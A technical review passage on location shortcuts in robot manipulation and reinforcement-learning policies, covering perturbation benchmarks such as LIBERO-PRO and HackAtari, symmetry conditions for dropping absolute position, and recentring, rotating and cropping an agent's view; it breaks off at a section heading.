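Five of the six models went to the old place in 796 of 800 episodes and never reached the moved object. This is the expected result of a location shortcut and is hard to explain otherwise, because the real target was in view. Under the new request, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA went to the place they associated with the scene, and the instruction made little difference, while the three π models went to the place they remembered for the named object. Both are location shortcuts, but they would need different changes to the training data.

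### Success by distance

Swapping two objects tests a policy at only one displacement, the distance between them. Moving the target in steps shows how the success rate changes with displacement. A policy that relies strictly on location should fail as soon as the target moves beyond the gripper's tolerance, while one that follows a relational rule should keep the same success rate until the target is out of reach.

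Zhou and colleagues plotted such a curve. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 "units", and π0.5 lasted until about 0.4. They did not define the unit, but Singh and Kanjilal (2026), who were testing their own robot policy in *RageVLA*, worked out from the released files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, which puts the limits at 14 cm and about 28 cm. Singh and Kanjilal also repeated the test for π0.5 on the ten tasks of the Object suite, with 200 episodes at each distance.

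| Target displaced by | π0.5 success, along x | π0.5 success, along y | Unsolvable episodes, x / y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 100% | 0 / 0 |
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% | 0 / 0 |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 61% | 0 / 0 |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 18.5% | 0 / 0 |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 7% | 0 / 20 |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% | 100 / 100 |

π0.5 fits neither prediction. Its success declines steadily, which suggests a pull towards the old place combined with some correction from sight. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they moved three objects in the Goal suite to places that had been empty. π0.5 first closed its gripper on the target in 100% of episodes when the move was under 20 cm, 55% at 20 to 30 cm, and 24% beyond that. π0-FAST fell from 80% to 50% to 3%. They suggest that the policy starts a remembered movement and that the cameras adjust it near the end, which works if the object is close to where the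 movement leads.

A smooth average curve can also hide large differences between objects. In the swap test on the full Object suite, π0.5 reached the alphabet soup in 21 of 50 episodes and the milk in none. A designer who sees only the average might think the policy is moderately reliable at 14 cm, when it may be reliable for only some of the objects and fail on the rest.

### Moving the camera or the arm

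Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made a wider set of changes to the same benchmark, including two that leave the objects where they are. They moved the outside camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. They also changed the arm's starting joint positions by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians. The table shows success rates for some of their ten models. They report 76.5% for OpenVLA on the unchanged tasks, well below the figure that Zhou and colleagues give for current models.

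| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Object layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 72.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 70.3% |

Changing the robot's starting pose causes larger drops than changing the layout, but these drops are weaker evidence of a location shortcut. "Go to the corner" works from all 48 starts on the grid, and an arm that always moves to one fixed point would also get there from a new pose. Failure from a new pose suggests instead that the policy memorised a sequence of movements or has seen too few poses. π0's fall from 94.2% to 6.6% suggests that it had not learned even the shortcut robustly.

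Moving the camera moves everything in the picture together, as a scene shift does, but it also changes which arm movement produces a given movement in the picture. Even a policy that seeks its target could therefore fail, unless it can work out where the camera is. In this test, OpenVLA-OFT kept 59.7% with the wrist camera, which travels with the gripper, and 16.8% without it. The wrist camera did not help when the arm started in another pose.

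The layout column combines scenes where Fei and colleagues added unfamiliar objects with scenes where they moved or turned the target. When they separated the two, extra objects barely affected several models, including π0 and π0-FAST, while moving the target lowered success much more.

### HackAtari: games made easier

If a perturbation makes a task harder, a lower score is only weak evidence of a shortcut. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making games easier. Their test suite, HackAtari, alters an Atari game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. The first release, *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations on 16 games, and the current one has more than 224 on over 33 games. In one variation of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, all the cars stand still. In a Space Invaders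 variation, the player's shields are 1 or 3 pixels further to the right, a change people often don't notice.

To check that the changes were easy, about 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. Human scores rose on 13 of 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, and a new maze layout lowered them notably on Ms. Pac-Man. The trained agents lost much of their score on most variations. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from pixels, lost more than half on 10 of the 15 games.

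These losses show that the agents had learned rules that depended on details of the original game, though not always on locations. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good clue to the ball's height. Agents learned to use the paddle, and they failed when it stopped moving or disappeared. This shortcut depends on relative positions, so an agent-centred frame would preserve it. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent highlighted the ball as well as both paddles, which could have led an observer to think the agent relied on the ball.

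Derstroff and colleagues compared world-frame and agent-centred inputs on ten HackAtari variations. The transformer lost 30% of its score with world-frame inputs and 4% with agent-centred ones, while the simpler network lost 62% and 7%. Only some of the variations move things, such as the ice floes in Frostbite or the kangaroo's starting position. Others hide the opponent in Pong or add gravity in Breakout. The pixel policy lost only 7% on these variations, although the same kind of policy had lost 88% when the picture shifted, so a policy can have a good HackAtari average and still depend almost completely on absolute position.

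### How results mislead

LIBERO-PRO's headline score is the mean over all types of change, so it can hide failures on changed positions and tasks. New colours and new wording leave every object in place, so a policy that repeats its training movements does well on them. Singh and Kanjilal separated these scores from those for positions and tasks. OpenVLA's total of 0.52 comes largely from its 0.95 on appearance and wording, and it scores 0.00 on positions and tasks. π0.5 has almost the same total, 0.53, but scores 0.11 on positions and tasks.

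Two benchmarks can also give different results for the same policy because they move objects by different amounts or in different ways. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT reached the correct object in 87.7% of the layout episodes in LIBERO-Plus, but in 0.2% of the swap episodes in LIBERO-PRO's Object suite. Calling a policy "robust to layout changes" therefore means little unless we know how far the object moved and whether another object now occupies its old place.

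Some test episodes cannot be solved. Singh and Kanjilal found that in LIBERO-PRO's distance test, moving the object 35 cm along x puts it beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. Along y, the basket falls off the table in one task at 28 cm and in four tasks at 35 cm, where a fifth task does not load. π0.5 fails at 35 cm whether or not these episodes are counted, but excluding them raises the success rate of Singh and Kanjilal's better policy at 35 cm along x from 44.5% to 83%. The test files also remove any object that would overlap the target's new position, so the larger displacements change more than the target.

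A changed instruction can fail to reach the policy. LIBERO-PRO's task loader takes the instruction from the name of the task file, and the perturbations change the text inside the file but not its name. With the usual evaluation scripts, the policy therefore receives the original instruction. The wording test then repeats the unperturbed test, and the task test gives the policy the old goal but scores it on the new one. Singh and Kanjilal cite a re-evaluation of π0.5 in which success on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26% once the policy received the correct instruction. The figures come from a discussion thread on the benchmark's code page, and Singh and Kanjilal did not rerun the evaluation. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports its results with a corrected loader. The position tests keep the original instruction, so this fault does not explain why the arms return to the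 old place.

An agent that relies on a shortcut can look partly successful by chance. In CoinRun, a script with no information about the coin collected it almost as often as the trained agent did. Blüml and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a random agent's score, measured separately on the original game and on each variation. Derstroff and colleagues instead measure how much of its score an agent keeps relative to the lowest possible score, which can make a failing agent look better than it is. In a game with scores from −100 to 100, an agent that falls from 100 to 0 has kept half its score by this measure, even if random play also scores 0.

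Accidental hits are less obvious on a robot. In two of Zhang and colleagues' five tasks, the swap put the target where other tasks' targets were during training, so an arm that closes its gripper there could be following a shortcut learned from another task. Their stricter count excludes these cases, which reduces the number of times π0.5 successfully reached the moved object from 42 to 29 out of 200.

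Perception failures and shortcuts are also easy to confuse, because an arm that returns to the old place may have failed to locate the target, or may have located it and gone to the old place anyway. To distinguish the two, Zhang and colleagues measured the models' attention from the object's name to each part of the image. Attention is the weight that a network gives to one part of its input when processing another. In π0.5, the moved object received 6.4 times the average attention for the image. In π0, it received slightly less than the average, so π0 probably had not connected the name with the object.

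They then blocked the routes by which the instruction affects the movement, one at a time. Blocking the route through the image cut π0.5's successes from 29 to 0, so the policy had been using the image. Blocking the direct route from instruction to movement raised them from 29 to 64, because that route had been pulling the arm back to the memorized location. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. Under the stricter count, neither intervention led π0 to reach the moved object.

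The distinction affects the remedy. Zhang and colleagues weakened the direct route and strengthened the one through the image while the policy was running. Without retraining, this raised π0.5's rate of reaching swapped objects in the Object suite from 22.0% to 52.6%. It did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name π0.5 did not reliably connect with the object in the image.

### A short protocol

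*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) checks robot benchmarks for faults including tasks that a shortcut can solve and differences too small to be statistically significant. LIBERO failed several of the checks. The following steps address these two faults for a policy that should go to a target.

1. Check the test before the policy. Print the instruction and the positions that the policy actually receives, and confirm with a scripted controller or a human operator that every episode has a solution. Report unsolvable episodes separately.

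2. Run each starting state twice, with and without the change, so that differences between starting states do not blur the comparison.

3. Move the target alone, in steps of a few centimetres or cells, until it reaches the edge of the agent's range. Include every direction, above all those where the target never was in training, and height if the task has it, as when a table is higher or lower. Leave the old place empty at first, then repeat some distances with a decoy there. If the policy receives world-frame input, add a scene shift or a coordinate offset.

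4. Record where the agent commits itself: the first object it touches, the point where the gripper first closes, or the cell where it stops. Sort these into the target, the old place and elsewhere, and keep them apart from task success. After the swap in the Spatial suite, SmolVLA reached the correct object in 88.8% of episodes and completed none of the tasks. Success alone would have made that look like a failure to find the object.

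5. Estimate how often a policy that cannot detect the target would reach it by accident in the same scenes, and show this rate beside the result.

6. Choose the number of trials from the precision required. For a success rate p over n independent episodes, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side. At p = 0.5 that is 14 percentage points for 50 episodes, 7 for 200 and 4.4 for 500. In the distance table, π0.5's 59.5% and 61% at 14 cm are therefore indistinguishable, while 39.5% and 18.5% at 21 cm differ clearly. The formula breaks down near zero, where 3/n is a better guide to the upper limit, so no successes in 50 episodes still allows a true rate of about 6%.

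7. Show results for each task and each training run. Fifty episodes of one task share the same objects, so they reveal little about other tasks, and an interval over episodes does not cover the differences between policies trained from different random seeds.

These steps make the change before the episode starts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the successor to LIBERO-PRO, also introduces changes during the episode. Moving the target after the arm starts moving would show directly whether the policy corrects its course or completes the movement it began.

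## Deciding whether absolute position matters to the task

A policy that fails when the scene is shifted may still have learned the right rule, because in some tasks the right action depends on where the agent is. If the floor has a hole that the policy's input leaves out, the agent can avoid it only by knowing its own position. A designer therefore has to check whether the task depends on absolute position before removing it from the input.

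### The symmetry condition

Let s be a state of the task and a an action. Let g be a shift or turn, gs the state after everything in it has moved by g, and ga the action after the same shift or turn, so a quarter-turn anticlockwise changes "right" to "up". The task is symmetric under g if, for every state and action,

R(gs, ga) = R(s, a) and P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a).

R is the reward, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. If everything moves together, the rewards stay the same and the outcomes of actions move in the same way.

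*Equivariant Q Learning in Spatial Action Spaces* (Wang, Walters and colleagues, 2021) states this condition for shifts and turns in a plane and adds that g must be reversible. According to the paper, the condition holds when one can describe the goal and the effects of actions without a coordinate frame imposed by the designer. Stacking blocks is an example, since a tower counts as a tower anywhere on the table. Some parts of the state and action can stay fixed. In the paper's tasks, g changes neither what the gripper is holding nor the choice between picking and placing.

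### Why dropping position then costs nothing

The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which γ is the discount factor:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q*(s′, a′).

To compute Q*, one can start with Q₀ = 0 everywhere and repeatedly insert the latest estimate into the right-hand side. *SIGMA* (2026), a study of traffic control, uses this procedure to prove the symmetry by induction. Q₀ is symmetric because it is zero everywhere. Now suppose that Qₙ(gs, ga) = Qₙ(s, a) for every state and action. Since g is reversible, we can write every next state as gs′ and every next action as ga′, so

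Qₙ₊₁(gs, ga) = R(gs, ga) + γ Σ_s′ P(gs′ | gs, ga) max_a′ Qₙ(gs′, ga′)

= R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Qₙ(s′, a′) = Qₙ₊₁(s, a).

Every estimate is therefore symmetric, and so is their limit, Q*. *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves the same result without induction by showing that Q*(s, a) and Q*(gs, ga) solve the same Bellman equation, which has only one solution.

If action a is best in state s, then ga is best in gs. For shifts on the grid, ga is the same as a, so a policy can ignore absolute position and still be optimal. *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* (Cioba, Kayal and colleagues, 2025) shows that in such cases one can treat each orbit as a single state and solve the smaller problem. It also adapts a standard bound on the reward an agent loses while learning. The bound grows with the square root of the number of state–action pairs, and symmetry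 replaces that number with the number of orbits. With one orbit for every 14 pairs, the bound falls by a factor of about 3.7.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The 7 by 7 grid violates it at the edges, because an agent at (6, 3) can move right but an agent at (7, 3) that tries to do so stays in place. The value of "right" can therefore differ between the two cells even when the displacement to the goal is the same. But the shortest route to a goal inside the grid never runs into an edge, so the best action still depends only on the displacement.

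The proof shows that a good policy without position exists, but training may not find it. "Go up and right" also ignores absolute position.

### Three tasks

Suppose an agent in an open room must fetch a key and take it to a door. The state consists of the positions of the agent, key and door, and whether the agent has the key. Shifting all three positions together changes neither the reward nor the best action, so the policy needs only the displacements from the agent to the key and to the door, and whether the agent has the key. On the 7 by 7 grid, this reduces 110,544 placements of agent, key and door to 15,624 pairs of displacements. The condition also holds for quarter-turns if the agent can open the door from any side. If the door opens from only one side, the state must include the direction it faces, and that direction must turn with everything else.

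Absolute position matters when the input leaves out a hazard at a fixed location. Suppose a row of nine cells has a pit in cell 5 that the input doesn't show, and the agent can step one cell to the right or jump two. From cell 4, with the goal in cell 8, it has to jump, because a step lands in the pit. From cell 3, with the goal in cell 7, it has to step, because a jump lands in the pit. The displacement to the goal is 4 in both cases, so a policy that receives only that displacement cannot get both right. A policy with world-frame input can learn to step from cell 3 and jump from cell 4.

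Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, tested this kind of failure on a 15 by 15 grid, using quarter-turns instead of shifts. The input included the coordinates of the agent and the goal but not those of the obstacles, which never moved. One agent had a network that enforced the symmetry, so it had to treat a scene and its quarter-turns alike. As the number of obstacles increased, this agent's returns fell much faster than those of the other methods, including an ordinary network.

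A broken symmetry in one cell also affects other cells, because the Bellman equation calculates each state's value from the values of the states that follow. Chang and colleagues prove that if assuming the symmetry changes any single update by at most δ, the optimal action values change by at most δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ when γ = 0.99. This bound can be too loose to show how much damage the errors do. Suppose one cell carries a penalty of 0.5 and its three counterparts under quarter-turns carry none. A symmetric model spreads the penalty evenly, at 0.125 per cell, so its largest error is 0.375 and the bound is 37.5, although reaching the goal is worth only 1.

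For a robot arm, the condition holds in the middle of the workspace but fails towards the edge. If a cup and the gripper both move 30 cm away from the robot's base, the displacement between them stays the same, but the arm may now be almost straight and unable to reach the cup.

The arm's mechanics can also break the symmetry well within reach. In *Where Does the Symmetry Break?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated policy, trained to insert a part into a vertical hole, on tilted holes. They converted the positions and orientations in its input to a frame attached to the hole, so that every hole looked vertical, and rotated its actions back. Tilting the hole still rotated the task relative to the robot's base and gravity. Success fell from 91% at the vertical hole to 89%, 73% and 45% as the hole tilted 15°, 30° and 45° away from the robot.

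The arm was clear of its joint limits in these tests, so limited reach did not cause the drop. At 30° and 45°, the arm gave way 1.6 times as easily along the hole's axis, and the load on its hand pulled at an angle to the hole. The policy also read the arm's joint angles, which still depended on the real tilt. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with the angles of an imaginary robot that had turned with the hole, success at 45° rose from 45% to 57%, so this part of the loss came from absolute pose information left in the input. Correcting the mechanics and the load as well raised success to 87%.

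A second policy's success rate fell only near the arm's physical limits. The policy did not read joint angles, the arm carried no load, and the controller made the gripper equally stiff in every direction. The policy succeeded 98% of the time with the hole tilted 30° sideways, but only 24% of the time with it tilted 45° towards the robot, where the arm started at a joint limit. Relaxing the joint limits in simulation raised the success rate at that 45° tilt to 96%.

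An approximate symmetry can still be useful. Huang and colleagues trained the first policy further in the hole's frame, for a fifth of the original training time. Its success rate on the full task at the three tilts away from the robot rose from 12–44% to 73–76%. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) cites evidence that symmetric networks often outperform ordinary ones even when the symmetry is imperfect, as when the camera views the scene from the side. But when Chang and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach a given position and orientation, the strictly symmetric agent became unstable or failed to learn. A designer who relies on an approximate symmetry should therefore compare the resulting policy with an ordinary one.

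### What visible walls and landmarks restore

The corridor breaks the condition because the pit stays behind when the agent and goal move. If the designer adds the pit to the input, a shift moves the pit too, and the condition holds again. The policy can then use the agent's displacement from the pit to decide when to jump. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise makes the goal part of the state, so that a shift or turn moves the agent and goal together, and proves that the optimal policy then has the symmetry. Adding walls and obstacles to the input works the same way.

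An agent can also use a landmark to locate something it cannot detect. If the pit is always two cells beyond a pillar, the displacement to the pillar is enough to locate the pit. The pillar must be in view when the agent has to choose, which a cropped image may prevent, and the agent must be able to tell it from any similar pillar that has no pit behind it.

Landmarks also make location shortcuts possible again, as the end wall did for the critic in CoinRun. But a policy that receives the pit's position can handle a pit in a new place if the position varied in the training data, whereas one that has learned "jump from cell 4" will fail when the pit moves.

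### Evidence that world-frame information helps

Several earlier studies found benefits from world-frame input or from a view of the whole scene. In each, something other than the frame could explain at least part of the benefit.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained simulated pedestrians with world-frame, agent-centred and heading-aligned inputs, combined with four ways of controlling movement. In their first comparison, 12 pedestrians crossed a circle, and those with heading-aligned input earned the most reward. They then trained pedestrians in four scenes, with eight runs for each combination, and measured the energy the pedestrians used. Agent-centred or heading-aligned input usually gave the best results. The exception was a scene with random starting points and goals, where world-frame input combined with velocity commands along the world's axes beat every other combination.

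They expected heading-aligned input to speed up learning, but they show learning speed only as training curves and base their conclusions on performance after 1,000 rounds of training. The controls may also explain the exception, because agents in the random scene often had to turn sharply, and velocity commands along the world's axes let them change direction immediately.

All three inputs included the agent's absolute position, so the study did not test what happens without it. Each policy also trained and ran in a single scene with fixed walls. Adding sensors that measured the distance to the walls helped little overall, probably because, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest, an agent could work out that distance from its position. As in the corridor, position was useful because it replaced missing information about something fixed.

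Liu, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Multi-View Perspectives on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Embodied Object Navigation*, trained agents to find a cardboard box in a simulated living room. Each agent used an onboard camera, an overhead view of the whole room, or both. The shortest solution took 32 actions in the easy task and 65 in the hard one. The table gives averages over five runs. The paper swaps the "easy" and "hard" captions on its tables, so the labels here follow its text.

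| View | Easy task: episodes to reach a reward of 0 | Easy task: final reward | Hard task: episodes to reach a reward of −60 | Hard task: final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on the agent | 27 | 62.55 | 84 | 59.97 |
| Overhead | 23 | 71.94 | 103 | 67.58 |
| Both | 12 | 84.16 | 86 | 67.04 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the agent's own camera speeds up early learning, the overhead view gives better results later, and the combination is best overall. But the agent's camera gives an early advantage only in the hard task, and the combination is clearly best only in the easy one. The overhead camera also showed parts of the room that the agent's camera could not see, so the two views differed in the amount of information as well as the frame. The room and the box's position never changed within a task, so an agent could also have succeeded by learning where the box was.

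*Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration* (2023) tested teams in the strategy game StarCraft II from starting positions that differed from those in training. On one map, where a flying unit had to spot the enemy for its teammates, agents using a standard algorithm with only local observations won 28% to 60% of games, depending on the set of starting positions. Agents given the full game state won 56% to 94%, and agents that built a picture of the whole game by exchanging messages won 69% to 96%.

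Each agent's copy of this picture was centred on that agent, so the improvement is evidence for sharing information, not for using world coordinates. On another map, however, the full game state reduced the win rate for all three sets of new starting positions, in one case from 63% to 16%.

In *EDEN* (2025), a study of robot navigation, agents that received their exact (x, y) coordinates failed to find a way to the goal when a wall affected the route. Agents succeeded when they instead received a code modelled on grid cells, neurons whose firing pattern reflects an animal's location. Both inputs describe position in a world frame, so how an input encodes position can matter as much as whether it includes position.

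*Dense Reward for Multi-View 3D Reasoning with Global Maps and Local Views* (2026) compared maps as input to a vision-language model, which answered questions about a scene without further training. The model scored 41.4 with a world-frame map, 45.5 with a map drawn from the viewer's position and 52.2 with both. This supports combining the two frames, but the model did not control anything.

People can also prefer a different frame from the one that suits a policy. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, gave their game-playing agents an agent-centred view because it helps agents generalise. Human players in pilot tests found the moving view confusing, so the final version showed them a fixed view of the room. A fixed map that is easier for a designer to read may therefore not suit the policy.

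### The decision rule

The input should keep absolute position only if the right action would change when the agent and everything else the input describes shift or turn together, while anything the input leaves out stays where it is. This test applies separately to each kind of shift or turn.

Absolute position matters to a task if moving everything in the scene together would change the correct action, regardless of what stayed fixed in training. In the cheese maze, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, but moving the mouse, walls and cheese together would not change the right route, so the policy does not need absolute position.

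Whether absolute position matters can depend on how the scene moves. For an arm working in the middle of a table, shifting the scene slightly across the table usually doesn't matter, but tilting it usually does, because gravity does not tilt with the scene.

In a simulator, the designer can check the condition by shifting everything in the input, taking the same action, and comparing the reward and next state with the original. A mismatch shows where the condition fails, but it is a reason to keep position only if it changes the best action. The edges of the 7 by 7 grid cause mismatches without changing the best action.

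If the correct action would change when the agent and the objects it observes shift together, the action depends on something that did not shift with them. If a sensor can detect that thing, the designer can add its position relative to the agent to the observation and repeat the check. Otherwise, the observation should keep absolute position. The policy can then learn a location shortcut, so the designer should test it with the target moved to new locations.

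## Recentring, rotating and cropping the agent's view

When a task does not depend on absolute position, the designer can remove it from the input. This takes one subtraction per object for a list of coordinates, but for an image the designer has to move the pixels. Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) measured how much this helps agents that learn games from the screen in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*. It helped a lot in some games and hardly at all in others. At first, the pixels of the avatar, the figure that represents the agent on the screen, still revealed which way was left.

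### From the screen to the policy and back

Suppose the agent on the 7 by 7 grid is at (2, 3), facing right, and the goal is at (4, 3), two cells ahead.

1. Recentring: slide the picture until the avatar is in the middle. To keep the whole room in view from any cell, the new canvas has to measure 13 by 13. The agent is then always at (7, 7), and the goal lands on (9, 7). Ye and colleagues call this step translation and fill the empty part of the canvas with black.

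2. Rotation: turn the picture until the avatar faces up. An agent that faces right needs a quarter-turn anticlockwise, which takes the goal from (9, 7) to (7, 9), straight above the agent.

3. Cropping: keep only a window around the avatar. A 5 by 5 window covers canvas cells 5 to 9 in both directions, so the goal is just inside it.

4. Turning the action back: the policy sees the goal above the agent and chooses "up". In the room, that would take the agent to (2, 4), away from the goal. The program therefore turns the action by the opposite angle, a quarter-turn clockwise, and sends "right" to the game.

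The table gives the action to send to the game for each heading.

| Agent faces | Turn of the picture | Policy chooses "up" | "right" | "down" | "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | none | up | right | down | left |
| Right | quarter-turn anticlockwise | right | down | left | up |
| Down | half-turn | down | left | up | right |
| Left | quarter-turn clockwise | left | up | right | down |

Recentring, rotating and cropping the view requires the avatar's position and heading. Ye and colleagues took the position from the game engine. If the engine does not supply it, they suggest finding the avatar with a simple object detector and inferring its heading from its recent actions.

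### Results on four games

Ye and colleagues trained agents on four games from GVGAI, a framework for testing game-playing programs. In Zelda, the player fetches a key and takes it to a door while avoiding enemies. Simple Zelda has no enemies or inner walls, and the player starts in the centre of the room. The key and the door were always on the player's left in the 1,190 training levels and on the right in the 1,190 test levels. For full Zelda, the agents trained on five human-designed levels and were tested on 45 others. In Boulderdash and Solarfox, the player collects diamonds, and the agents again trained on five levels.

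Cropping a view around the avatar also recentres it, so the three operations allow only six combinations. Ye and colleagues trained three agents for each combination and tested each agent 20 times per level. The table shows the share of test games the agents won.

| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Boulderdash | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.0% |
| Rotated | 70.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
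| Recentred | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 86.1% |
| Recentred and rotated | 49.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 55.1% |
| Recentred and cropped | 14.9% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 90.7% |
| All three | 62.9% | 22.0% | 1.0% | 86.4% |

On full Zelda, the three operations worked only in combination. They also lowered the win rate on the training levels from 76.7% to 65.7%. Ye and colleagues think the other agents memorised their five training levels. They suggest that a small window looks much the same in many levels, so what an agent learns from it carries over to new ones.

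Solarfox needs a different view because the player's ship never stops moving and has to avoid bullets and the edges of the screen, so distances from the ship matter most. Recentring alone raised wins from 49.0% to 86.1%. Rotation alone greatly reduced wins, even in the training levels, where they fell from 87.7% to 29.5%. Without recentring, each turn of the ship probably moves everything, including the ship itself, to a different part of the picture.

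In Boulderdash, agents won at most 30% of games with any of the views, even in training. The player has to collect ten diamonds before leaving, and the screen doesn't show how many it has collected.

These are early results from a small network with three convolutional layers, and with a 22.0% win rate the agent still loses nearly four in five new Zelda levels. The comparisons between views are more useful to a designer than the scores.

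### Why recentring left the agent going left

In Simple Zelda, every agent won nearly all its training games, but the recentred agents lost 96% of the test games. The key and the door were on the player's left in every training level, so "go left" earned full reward in both views. Recentring does not remove this kind of direction shortcut, which is like "go up and right" on the 7 by 7 grid.

Rotating the view can remove it if the starting direction varies. Ye and colleagues started the player facing one of the four directions at random, so no single direction in the picture led to the key, as with the corner goal in a heading-aligned frame.

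Each test level is also presumably a training level turned by 180 degrees around the player's start. There are 35 × 34 = 1,190 ways to place a key and a door on 35 cells, so the training set probably contained every arrangement on the left half of the room. In the rotated view, a player facing right in a test level sees almost the same picture as a player facing left in the matching training level.

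This may also explain why rotation did so well without recentring, which Ye and colleagues found surprising. The player starts in the middle of the room, so the picture is already centred when the game begins. In any case, 70.5% and 62.9% are hard to tell apart when the spread between agents is about 10 percentage points.

The agents with a recentred and rotated view won 49.0% of the test games. They should have won nearly all of them if the match had been perfect, so the picture probably still contained some clue to the room's own axes.

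### The frame or the smaller view

Cropping the view around the agent keeps the agent in the same place in the picture and reduces how much it sees. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments that separate these two effects. The agents received written instructions in a 9 by 9 room. They learned to find ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, and were then tested on putting the other seven there. Each condition had five agents.

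The agents succeeded in 40% of test episodes with a fixed view of the whole room, and in 60% with a 5 by 5 window that moved with them. Agents that saw a three-dimensional version of the task in first person reached 63%, so the moving view accounted for most of the difference in success between the flat and three-dimensional worlds.

To check whether the limited view explained the benefit, Hill and colleagues enlarged the moving window until it always showed the whole room. Success was 64%, statistically indistinguishable from the 60% with the small window. The benefit therefore came from centring the view on the agent, not from limiting what it showed. They also trained agents with a fixed view at the same reduced resolution, to rule out an effect of pixel size, but they report no score for those agents.

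Another possible explanation was that a carried object hid the agent in the fixed view, whereas the agent was always in the centre of the moving view. Making the agent visible behind the object did not help, as success was 38%, compared with 42% when the object hid the agent.

Cropping helped considerably in full Zelda but not here. This may be because the five Zelda levels used for training contain few complete layouts but many small windows. Hill and colleagues tested new combinations of verb and object rather than targets in new places, so their result supports the agent-centred frame in general but does not measure its effect on location shortcuts.

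### Actions in the same frame as the view

In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) tested every combination of two frames for vision and two for action. Their task was based on an experiment with chimpanzees. The learning agent played a subordinate animal, which gained 1,000 points for taking food that a dominant animal could not see and lost 1,000 for taking food that the dominant could see. The agent received either a world-frame map or a heading-aligned view. It moved either north, south, east and west or forward, backward, left and right.

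Only agents with a heading-aligned view and heading-aligned actions learned the task well. They took the food in 93.38% of the episodes where they should have taken it, and left it in 99.3% of those where they should have left it. With a world-frame map and world-frame actions, the figures were 78.49% and 95.89%, and a world-frame map with heading-aligned actions gave similar results.

With the worst combination, the agent took the permitted food in only 32.59% of episodes. The paper attributes this figure to world-frame vision and actions, but it has just given 78.49% for that combination. The lower figure almost certainly belongs to the remaining pair, a heading-aligned view with world-frame actions, which corresponds to skipping step 4 above. The agent sees food straight ahead, but its input does not include its heading, so it cannot tell whether "ahead" is north or east.

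Before these trials, Labash and colleagues had trained the same network, without its memory, to judge from the first frame whether the dominant agent could see the food. The network exceeded 90% accuracy after four passes through the data with world-frame input, but reached only about 83% after twenty with heading-aligned input.

The starting positions help to explain this. The dominant and the food could appear anywhere in a 5 by 5 area, with the dominant facing any of four ways, giving 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 arrangements. The subordinate started in any row of the first column, always facing east. Its row doesn't affect the answer, and on a world-frame map it changes only the subordinate's own entry. In the subordinate's frame, it shifts the positions of both the dominant and the food. An agent-centred frame works well for deciding where to go, but it can complicate a question about two other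 objects.

### Clues in the avatar's pixels

Recentring and rotation are meant to produce the same picture when the agent and its surroundings are moved or turned together, so any remaining difference can reveal absolute position or direction. A designer can check for such differences before training by taking pictures of the agent and its surroundings in two parts of the room, or before and after a quarter-turn, then processing both pictures and subtracting one from the other. Only a test of the trained policy can show whether the policy uses any difference that remains.

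In Ye and colleagues' first experiments on Simple Zelda, agents still went left when all three operations were combined. The avatar was a small drawing that rotated with the picture, so its pixels showed how far the picture had turned and therefore which way was left in the room. Ye and colleagues discovered the problem by examining recordings of play.

They replaced the avatar with a single-coloured square, which looks the same after any quarter-turn. This improved test performance in every experiment, and the results in the table above include this change. The random starting direction was also necessary, because an agent that always starts facing the same way can memorise its opening moves. Replacing all the other objects with squares as well made little further difference, so the drawings of the key and the door do not seem to explain the remaining test failures.

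### Scoreboards and timers

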